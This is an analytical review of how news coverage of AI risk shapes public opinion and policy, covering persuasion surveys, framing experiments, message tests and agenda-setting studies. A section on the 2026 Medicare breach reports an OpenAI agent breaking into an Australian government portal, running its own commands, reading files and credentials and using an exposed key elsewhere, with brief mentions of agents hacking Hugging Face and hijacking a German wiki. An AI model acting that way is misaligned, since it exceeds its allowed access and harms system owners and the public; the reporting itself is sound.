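In the April 2023 surveys, the Existential Risk Observatory also asked whether AI laboratories should pause training of systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The share answering "Yes" rose from 24 to 39 percent after people saw an item. Support for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly rose from 22 to 35 percent. The Observatory reports 300 participants for this part, but it lists the same seven items with 50 people each, which would make 350.

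The paper concludes that most participants thought development should stop or that a pause was worth considering. That majority depends on counting "Maybe" answers, which together with "Yes" answers total 73 percent for a laboratory pause. Even after seeing an item, 61 percent did not answer "Yes".

The share of people answering "Yes" to the laboratory pause was highest after the CNN and CNBC items, at 54 percent each. In both items a professor argued for a pause, so respondents were saying whether they agreed with someone they had just heard. The share answering "Yes" fell after a Fox item.

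If the items caused all of the rise in support for a laboratory pause, their persuasion rate was 0.15/0.76, or about 20 percent. That matches the rate for free subscriptions to the *Washington Post*, which had weeks to influence people's votes. But answering a survey question takes less effort than voting, and repeating the questions probably caused some of the rise.

### A book talk at Harvard

The before-and-after design has the same problem when the message is a live event. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky on the danger of superintelligent AI. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on this danger. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. Questions from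 the audience followed.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees, who completed surveys both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose between broad bands and the median could only jump from one band's midpoint to the next. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one after the event, and six gave a lower one.

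Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had heard a little about it, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This fits the prediction that messages are more persuasive to people who start out less certain.

It could also be partly an illusion, because the survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard an hour of surprising arguments might have rated their earlier knowledge lower than people who heard nothing surprising. Asking the question at the start would have ruled this out.

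The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In polls with the same wording, 70 percent of American voters agreed in July 2023, and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected. They add that people may have felt some pressure to report more worry after a talk that urged it, even though the poll was anonymous.

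### Arguments without a news story

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested whether short arguments change people's views of AI risk in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They asked how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power, presented one of eleven arguments, and then asked again. As something like a placebo, one of the eleven consisted only of the claim that AI might contribute substantially to making music, which they introduced as a reason AI might threaten humanity.

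In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 points for the ten real arguments, compared with 6.8 points in the Observatory's first round. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least as uneven as this one, with 100 people going up and 75 going down, would occur about 7 percent of the time. Counting only rises, as the Observatory's awareness measure does, would classify a fifth of people as having become more aware.

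The question format also changed the answers. People using a slider changed their estimates more, both up and down, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People who chose between ranges on buttons gave lower initial estimates. Grace describes the poll as small and scrappy, but a larger poll would have the same problems.

Participants rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, but it came third from last at raising estimates. How compelling people say a message is may therefore be a poor guide to whether it persuades them.

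Counterarguments affected people's estimates more than any argument did. In an early version, Grace and Young listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. When they removed the objections, estimates rose overall. This compares separate rounds with few people, but it suggests that an article that gives the case for worry and then a rebuttal, as reporters often do by quoting a sceptic, might leave readers less worried than before. At Harvard, Kestin raised objections and estimates still rose, but Soares was there to answer them.

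The argument that experts give extinction a substantial chance, such as 5 percent, did worst. Participants' initial estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11 percent, so those who trusted the experts had reason to lower their estimates. A reporter who quotes a figure of 5 percent as alarming may therefore reassure some readers. The ranking of the arguments is rough, because only about 45 people were tested on each.

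### Randomised experiments with articles about AI

Longer texts can have larger effects, at least on people who read them. In a May 2024 survey experiment with 3,165 Americans, researchers gave some participants a 426-word mock news article on the benefits of AI and others a 405-word article on its risks. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. The risk article warned, for instance, that students might stop learning to write. All participants saw a one-sentence definition of AI, and a control group read nothing else.

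The risk article lowered belief that AI would have good effects in these areas by 0.80 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and the benefits article raised it by 0.40. Support for further development fell by 0.67 points after the risk article and rose by 0.24 after the other. (The researchers give exactly the same two figures for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.)

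Support for federal regulation changed much less. It rose by 0.21 points after the risk article and did not change reliably after the benefits article. The risk article also reduced trust in science by 0.22 points and strengthened the view that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI applications. A campaign that uses bad news about AI to win support for regulation may therefore also reduce trust in the scientists it wants people to listen to.

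These effects are probably larger than an ordinary article would produce. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page, but could not apply that rule to the control group, which had no article to read. That left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. Unless the researchers deliberately put more people in the control group, the rule removed hundreds of impatient readers from the other two, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable. A real news site's audience includes those readers. Visitors to the German homepage, who saw a single item briefly, learned a fact from it but did not change their opinions.

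An earlier American experiment used one sentence for each side instead of an article. Support for developing AI was 58 percent among people who saw no message, 59 percent among those who read that it could solve many of the world's problems, and 55 percent among those who read that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity".

Newer experiments measure other outcomes, such as trust in AI. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* gave 862 people in Germany news-style articles that presented AI as either progress or a risk, and found that the progress version increased trust. A second experiment, with 868 people, compared the same two framings in a conversation with a chatbot.

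### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. A *Nature* editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender also urged readers of *Scientific American* to focus on real harms. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) disputes the *Nature* editorial.

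*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. The talk would first have to cause something, such as more hype and investment, which would then have to take attention away from those harms. Either step could fail. For example, the success of ChatGPT might have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but it questions whether talk of extinction made them prominent.

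Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract readers from those harms. In 2024 they ran three experiments, with preregistered hypotheses, on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific and balanced for gender and ideology. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

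Three groups of participants each read five headlines with opening sentences. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone. A control group read no headlines. Depending on the experiment, all participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years or how serious they would be.

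The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. With 69 registered hypotheses, some results would look significant by chance, so the last column gives P values adjusted for the number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

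| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

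Only one of these results supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms as less serious, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, and the result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. It deserves some weight, because a large catastrophe could plausibly make a biased hiring program look minor. But the third experiment was larger and found a small change in the opposite direction. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment is unlikely. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points.

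The participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes this as much greater worry about the present. That description fits the ratings of likelihood and capability, but participants expected the two kinds of harm to be about equally serious if they happened.

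A rating scale may also miss distraction, because people with limited attention can still rate every harm nine out of ten. A question that makes people choose, such as which of two harms the government should deal with first, would be a better test. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings, but their main argument relies on the ratings.

The larger gap is that findings about readers may not hold for institutions. A newspaper has a limited number of reporters who understand AI, and one who spends a week on a warning about superintelligence can't spend that week investigating a welfare agency's faulty algorithm. An experiment on readers' attitudes cannot detect that loss, because the readers never see the missing article. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting the finding as evidence that individuals are not distracted from present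 risks, but not as evidence about institutions' agendas, funding or regulators' attention. In the university's statement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Stories about extinction do not necessarily take space from stories about other AI harms, though. An editor interested in extinction might hire an AI reporter who also covers faulty algorithms, and the added AI stories might replace stories about smartphones. Researchers could test for displacement by counting stories about bias, fraud and surveillance at the same outlets in the weeks before and after a surge of extinction stories, and comparing the change with that at outlets that largely ignored the surge. Existing counts show only which AI harms got more space, not whether coverage of one reduced coverage of another.

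### Whether to lead with extinction or with jobs and children

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about how to talk about the risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise campaigners to start with harms closer to people's lives, especially harms to jobs and children. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI regulation.

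Their main evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times, so the messages can be compared quite precisely.

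Jobs came first, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people do not reject every message about mass death. Mental health also scored poorly, largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. Because one awkward sentence can lower a whole theme's score, the three sentences about existential risk are also weak evidence of how people respond to that theme.

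The test measures which message people prefer, which may not be the one that changes their views or actions. It did not measure participants' views before and after, or require them to sign anything. AI Impacts' music argument shows the danger of relying on such judgments. The method also gives only relative scores, which don't show how many of the 18 messages worked, if any. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. This weakens the case for using the winning theme to get people to act.

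Trippenbach and colleagues also offer psychological reasons for the result. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage more easily with subjects they can connect to their own lives. These tendencies are known from other research, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the tendencies affect how people respond to messages about AI.

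Its search data are more suggestive. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low from 2021 to 2025, with a small peak after prominent researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news reports about people who had died following conversations with chatbots, including the teenagers Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose after the August 2025 reports on Raine's death. News of real deaths evidently interested people more than a general warning did. But the warning was not about something that had already happened, and an actual incident of an AI system escaping control might also attract searches.

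Opinion polls do not clearly favour either side. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, the foundation found that 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. The paper also reports that around 60 percent are concerned about loss of control over AI. People seem about equally worried by each subject when a pollster raises it.

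The evidence for leading with extinction comes mainly from the before-and-after tests. After seeing the Observatory's items, people were more worried about extinction and more willing to support a pause, and the Harvard audience shifted the same way. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which had control groups, confirm that headlines about extinction make it seem more plausible and suggest that campaigners can use them without making people care much less about bias or lost jobs. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. The Observatory's awareness surveys have since recorded a rise, between December 2025 and 2026, but nobody knows how much campaigners' warnings contributed to it.

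The disagreement is partly about what a message should achieve. A group that wants AI to rank higher among voters' priorities needs to talk about the subject that most people respond to. But a campaign for an international halt to the training of more powerful systems needs to show people a reason for a halt, and people who fear losing their jobs might ask for retraining grants instead. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also protect against catastrophe, but they admit that it might lead only to age limits for chatbots.

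No published comparison settles the question. The Observatory measured changes but didn't try other themes. The Seismic Foundation did compare themes, but not by the changes they produced. The article on everyday harms in the May 2024 experiment raised support for regulation, but nobody tested it against an equally long article on extinction. Hoes and Gilardi came closest to such a test. They showed some people headlines about extinction and others headlines about immediate harms, then recorded support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Their data are public, so other researchers could compare the two groups on those questions.

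A dedicated experiment would randomly assign people to read one of four articles of equal length, on AI and extinction, AI and jobs, AI and children, or an unrelated topic. The researchers would invite everyone to sign a real petition and interview them again a month later. To reliably detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two articles, they would need nearly 1,600 people per article at the final interview, or about 6,300 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that, so the cost is not prohibitive.

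### Designs and results compared

| Study | Design | Sample | Main effect | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, first round | Before and after, no control group | 500 people, 50 per item | Estimated chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3% | Same session |
| Existential Risk Observatory, second round | Before and after, no control group | 350 people, 50 per item | About 30% to 52% more aware | Same session |
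| Existential Risk Observatory, pause questions | Before and after, no control group | 300 people | "Yes" to a laboratory pause rose from 24% to 39% | Same session |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after a talk, no control group | 89 people | Estimated chance of catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9% | End of the event |
| AI Impacts | Before and after one of eleven arguments, including an irrelevant one | 500 people in the main round | Estimated chance of catastrophe rose by 1.3 points | Same session |
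| Mock articles, May 2024 | Randomised, with a control group | 3,165 people | Support for AI development fell by 0.67 of a point after the risk article (scale 1 to 7) | Same session |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Three randomised experiments with control groups | 10,800 people | AI seemed more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.25 to 0.28 of a point (scale 1 to 5); no consistent fall in concern about present harms | Same session |
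| Trippenbach and colleagues | Repeated choices among 18 messages | 1,063 people | Jobs ranked first and existential risk last | No change measured |

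## How coverage reaches policymakers

Legislators have little time for AI because they must also deal with budgets, housing and wars. Coverage can still lead officials to pay more attention to AI, even if it changes few readers' minds, because some officials read it.

### Routes from the news to government

Officials read the news themselves. For example, a hack of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's AI agents became public in July 2026. On August 4 a group of US state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law, citing "facts already in the public record". The officials were therefore acting on published information, but that record includes companies' own statements as well as journalism, and the letter doesn't show how much of it reporters had uncovered.

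Officials also use the news to judge what the public thinks, partly because few citizens tell them directly. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) describes research by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson on government consultations about AI. The United States received 326 submissions, Australia 510 and Colombia 73, mostly from academics, companies and policy insiders. To learn what everyone else thinks, officials have to rely on polls, constituents' letters and the news. If newspapers sound more worried than their readers are, officials may overestimate public worry.

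Reporters' questions can force officials to address subjects they would rather avoid. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed to news outlets that OpenAI had sent it a report about a German wiki that the company's agents had hijacked. According to Fortune, the Commission would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because the EU's AI Act gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe.

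Finally, officials can use coverage to justify what they already wanted. A minister who has already drafted a law may cite a front-page story as proof that the country needs it. The story may then persuade colleagues without having changed the minister's mind. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the story persuaded the minister, who might give the same speech either way.

A focusing event is political scientists' term for a sudden, striking event that makes people notice a problem. In John Kingdon's 1984 theory, a policy window, or short period when a new law becomes possible, opens when officials have noticed a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready and the political mood is favourable. For example, if an AI system shut down a hospital's computers, supporters of a safety bill already in draft might get it passed within months. Without a draft, attention might move on before anyone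 wrote one. News coverage can make the problem widely known and may affect the political mood, but it rarely produces a workable proposal.

### Whether public discussion leads Congress

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether attention to AI spreads from the public and the press to the US Congress. The data, from January 2017 to December 2019, include about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence".

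Schiff used keyword lists to measure three frames. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, the ethics frame covers problems such as bias, safety and human rights, and the competition frame concerns rivalry with other countries, especially China. A message counted towards a frame if it contained at least one keyword from that frame's list, so it could count towards all three. This method suits short messages better than newspaper articles, because a long article will often contain a word from every list. By this measure, 68 percent of the *Times* articles used the ethics frame, compared with 5 percent of the public's messages.

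Schiff then looked for patterns in the weekly counts, starting with ARIMA models that compared two groups at a time. These models tested whether, allowing for trends, one group posted or published more about AI in weeks when the other did. The table shows how much the second group's output rose, relative to a normal week, when the first group's rose by one standard deviation. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level.

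| First group | Second group | All AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Congress | 22.4%* | 20.2%* | 13.1% | 3.7% |
| *New York Times* | Congress | 13.1%* | 18.0%* | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Congress | *New York Times* | 8.5%* | 9.0%* | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| Congress | Public | 2.4%* | 1.7%* | 2.8% | 1.4% |

The largest effect, a 22.4 percent increase, amounts to about one and a half extra congressional messages about AI a week. The percentage may be too high because it is based on a normal rate of 6.7 messages a week, while 1,477 messages over three years is more than nine a week. At that higher rate, the increase would be about 16 percent.

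These models compare what both groups did in the same week, so they can't show which group leads. The statistical evidence for a link between the public and Congress is almost equally strong in either direction, with P values of 0.003 and 0.002. The percentages probably differ so much because there were only a handful of congressional messages, so their number varied proportionally more from week to week than that of the public's 31,000.

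The second kind of model, vector autoregression, is a better test of whose attention comes first. It predicts each group's output from the output of all three groups over the previous two weeks. Schiff found that public messages helped to predict what Congress would post next, beyond what Congress's own recent messages predicted, so public attention came first. Public messages accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress's messages did not help to predict the public's. The *Times* had a smaller estimated effect on Congress, and the margin of error included zero.

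This is some evidence that public discussion led policymakers' attention to AI in general. The result is surprising because a 2019 study of 100 policy topics, which Schiff cites, found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. Part of the explanation may be that people who add #AI to their messages are probably more interested in the technology than most voters, and some of them work on it. An outside event could also have prompted them to post first and members of Congress a week later, and Schiff warns against reading the results as proof of cause.

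Schiff had also expected legislators to listen to the public especially closely about ethics, since ordinary people bear many of AI's harms, but the results showed no sign of this. The results are weaker evidence for Schiff's conclusion that the public influences Congress only when discussing economic benefits. Judging by their P values, the estimates for innovation (20.2 percent) and ethics (13.1 percent) each have a margin of error of more than 15 points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

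Congress became much more interested in the ethics of AI. The share of its AI messages that used the ethics frame rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Much of legislators' interest must have come from sources other than the public, perhaps from experts. In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation on the same period, Schiff (2022) concluded that experts still largely set the American agenda on AI.

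Newspapers might also reach Congress indirectly, by starting public discussion that legislators then notice. King and colleagues' randomized experiments showed that articles can start public discussion of other subjects. But in Schiff's data, weeks with more *Times* articles about AI did not have more #AI messages. All of this evidence predates ChatGPT. At the time, members of Congress together posted about AI once or twice a day, and most voters had never used a chatbot.

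### What legislators respond to

A field experiment gives firmer evidence of what catches a legislator's attention. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked links to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

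Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent over the control group, and a story increased it by 34 percent. The researchers concluded that the two worked equally well. These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 1,000 control offices had responded, 64 would have responded to expert information and 67 to a story. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more, as did those in more professional legislatures.

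Emails about ethics worked as well as emails about economic competition. This is compatible with Schiff's findings about Congress, because a legislator's staff may open a think tank's email about bias but ignore what strangers post about it. For journalists, the encouraging result is that a story about a person or event can interest legislators in a technical subject as much as an expert briefing can. However, a think tank sent these stories directly to legislators' offices, and a newspaper article has to reach them without that help. Clicking on a link also doesn't mean that a legislator will vote for a bill.

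What politicians say about AI seems to depend heavily on their roles. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, studied German debate from November 2017 to November 2019, a year either side of the country's national AI strategy. They coded 6,421 statements by politicians, officials, companies, scientists and interest groups, recording who made each statement and which policy area the speaker connected with AI. Of these statements, 2,081 came from parliamentary debates, 3,762 from comments on a government consultation and 578 from 281 randomly selected articles in two quality newspapers, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. They also used software to count words associated with each policy area in 4,038 documents.

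Newspapers and the consultation focused on technology. Parliament talked more about government operations and international cooperation, and also about civil rights, labour and education. Parties in the governing coalition kept closely to the subjects in the national strategy, while the opposition raised others. For example, the far-right AfD linked AI to crime, and the Greens to the environment.

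Parliament probably did not simply take its view of AI from these two newspapers, because the subjects would then have matched better. Newspapers could still have influenced when politicians talked about AI, even if parties decided which aspects of it to discuss. Lemke and colleagues could not test that, because they compared the overall content of the debates rather than which came first. The newspaper statements they analyzed also show officials using the press to promote their own concerns. The health ministry talked only about health and the transport ministry only about transport.

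### The Medicare breach

In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Researchers use the site to look up totals, and it is separate from the systems that hold patients' claims. Documents that a minister later released show what officials did before the public knew about the break-in.

OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to find government spending per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then found a way to run its own commands on the Medicare portal's server, and it read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

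The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email |
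| September 15 | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| September 29 | OpenAI apologises |
| October 6 | An OpenAI executive appears before a parliamentary inquiry |
| November 10 | The government accepts all the recommendations of an urgent review |
| November 23 | A minister releases almost 100 pages of emails and texts at a senator's request |

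Before September 24, the government was responding only to the breach itself and OpenAI's email, because no newspaper had reported the breach. Staff investigated the portal and began to secure it, and Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay. The first stories, such as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), covered Albanese's announcement to reporters in New York. On the same day, the government set up a taskforce and announced a forensic investigation, which it must have planned before it could see any coverage.

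Expected coverage may have mattered even then. The released messages show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A government that expects a story to come out has a reason to tell it first, with a taskforce already in place. The messages do not show whether Albanese would have kept quiet if no reporter could have found out.

The government had also begun to toughen its policy before the breach became public. In December 2025, its National AI Plan had dropped a promise of mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, according to Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*. But by July 2026, the government had created an Office of AI to oversee the design of national standards. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the government had been stepping up its talk of regulation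 before the incident and was preparing AI laws for 2027.

Ministers used the breach to support these plans. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Albanese called it "a clear illustration of why we are moving to establish Australian standards for AI". An assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, said it confirmed the government's priorities were right, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reported that the government had "seized on the breach" to bolster its case for joining an international call for control of the most advanced models. In Kingdon's terms, the breach was a focusing event that came when a proposal was already being prepared.

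Reporters added details that neither side had volunteered. The Australian broadcaster ABC obtained and published the text of OpenAI's September 10 email. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* mocked the email's tone, including the sign-off "Best". In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no sign that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or similar keys). Yet News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) lists credentials among the things that OpenAI later admitted the model had accessed, so readers could see that the first account was wrong or incomplete.

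OpenAI's statement also corrected the government. On September 24 Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agents' visits to three other agencies' sites appeared "entirely normal". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access to more than one Australian government website. For example, its models had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve survey statistics. Press coverage may have prompted this fuller account, but OpenAI was also answering to a government investigation.

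At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again and supported mandatory reporting of breaches. By then the story had dominated Australian headlines, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Australians were already wary of AI in August, when 44 percent saw it as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity in a JWS Research poll. Without a comparable poll from October, nobody can say how much the coverage added to this wariness. But the August figures gave ministers a reason to think strict rules would be popular.

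In November the Australian government announced a new AI safety regulator with power to impose heavy penalties. Reports differed on how firmly the government had committed to other measures. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* said that Australia would make AI companies report immediately when their models go rogue. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, a summary of a *Guardian* article, said that several of the 18 recommendations asked the government only to consider such measures, including a new criminal offence for developers who fail to prevent harm. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reported that the safety rules still depend on a bill the government plans to introduce in 2027.

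The breach probably made the rules on reporting breaches stricter and more urgent, because the government itself had waited almost three months to learn what had happened. Coverage probably made it harder for ministers to let the matter drop, but this effect has not been measured, and most of the government's response would make sense without any coverage. A fairer test would compare governments that suffered similar breaches but received very different amounts of coverage.

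### AI in the 2026 midterms

It is not yet clear how much AI mattered to voters in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Some members of Congress had taken up the subject. Greg Casar (2026), a Democrat from Texas, wrote to Altman on August 10 about the incidents disclosed in July, and again on September 2 to complain that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for. But such letters show attention from politicians, which can be high even when voters care little about an issue.

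Asking voters an open-ended question about which issues decided their vote would give the most direct evidence of how much AI mattered in the election. A win by a candidate who campaigned on AI would be weak evidence, because voters may have chosen that candidate for their party or their positions on other issues.

Voters can also care about an issue but be unable to choose between candidates on it, because both candidates hold the same view. AI was once close to being such an issue. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, draws on a survey of state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and a study of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found broad support for early AI regulation in both parties, though only 129 of the 7,355 legislators emailed took part in the survey.

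The parties found it harder to cooperate on AI as it became tied to subjects they already fought over, as lobbyists organised, and as proposals grew more demanding. Legislators could sometimes avoid a fight by treating a bill as part of a less divisive policy area, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". If the parties keep moving apart on AI, voters will find it easier to choose between candidates on the issue, and AI could affect elections more even if public concern stays the same.

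### Whether coverage follows politicians

Politicians make news, so coverage of AI may increase because they are already paying attention to it. Several of the findings above fit this explanation. The Medicare story began with a prime minister's announcement, and German ministries used newspapers to promote their own concerns. In Schiff's same-week models, congressional messages are associated with more *Times* articles, and *Times* articles with more congressional messages.

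Coverage that starts with a politician can still influence politics. Albanese chose when to announce the breach, but did not choose to publish OpenAI's email. The American attorneys general and Casar responded to incidents that were already public. Coverage and politicians probably influence each other, and politicians and companies likely have the most control at the start of a story, when they hold most of the information.

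Researchers could use King and colleagues' coin-toss method to measure the press's share of that influence, because politicians don't affect which week the coin selects. They would count legislators' statements about AI in weeks with and without the extra articles. Schiff's data show about nine congressional messages a week. At that rate, researchers would need about 175 pairs of weeks to detect a 10 percent increase reliably, even if the weekly numbers varied only by chance. King and colleagues completed 35 pairs in 18 months. If members of Congress now post about AI ten times as often, about 18 pairs would be enough.

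## Campaigns to win coverage and reach the public directly

Politicians and companies make news by announcing decisions and products. Campaigners rarely have either, so they have to create an event for reporters to cover. The best-known examples in AI are three open letters, two from the Future of Life Institute and one from the Center for AI Safety, both American non-profits that work on extreme risks. Companies and their allies more often pay for attention, through advertising and sponsored posts.

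### How a campaign makes news

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Because the statement is so short, potential signatories have little to object to, and reporters can print all of it.

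Famous signatories get a statement into the news, though coverage of them may leave less space for its argument. Reporters had heard many AI researchers call for caution before the 2025 petition to ban AI "superintelligence", but not alongside both Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former aide, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the prince before the AI pioneer. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) ran pictures of Prince Harry, Bannon and the rapper will.i.am.

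Bloomberg's story is timestamped 4:01 a.m. UTC, one minute past midnight in New York, which suggests but doesn't prove that an embargo expired at midnight. A campaign can instead offer an exclusive, which gives one outlet a reason to feature the story prominently but gives its rivals less reason to run it. Build American AI, an industry-backed advocacy group, chose an exclusive for a campaign in August 2026 and gave the announcement to Axios first, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

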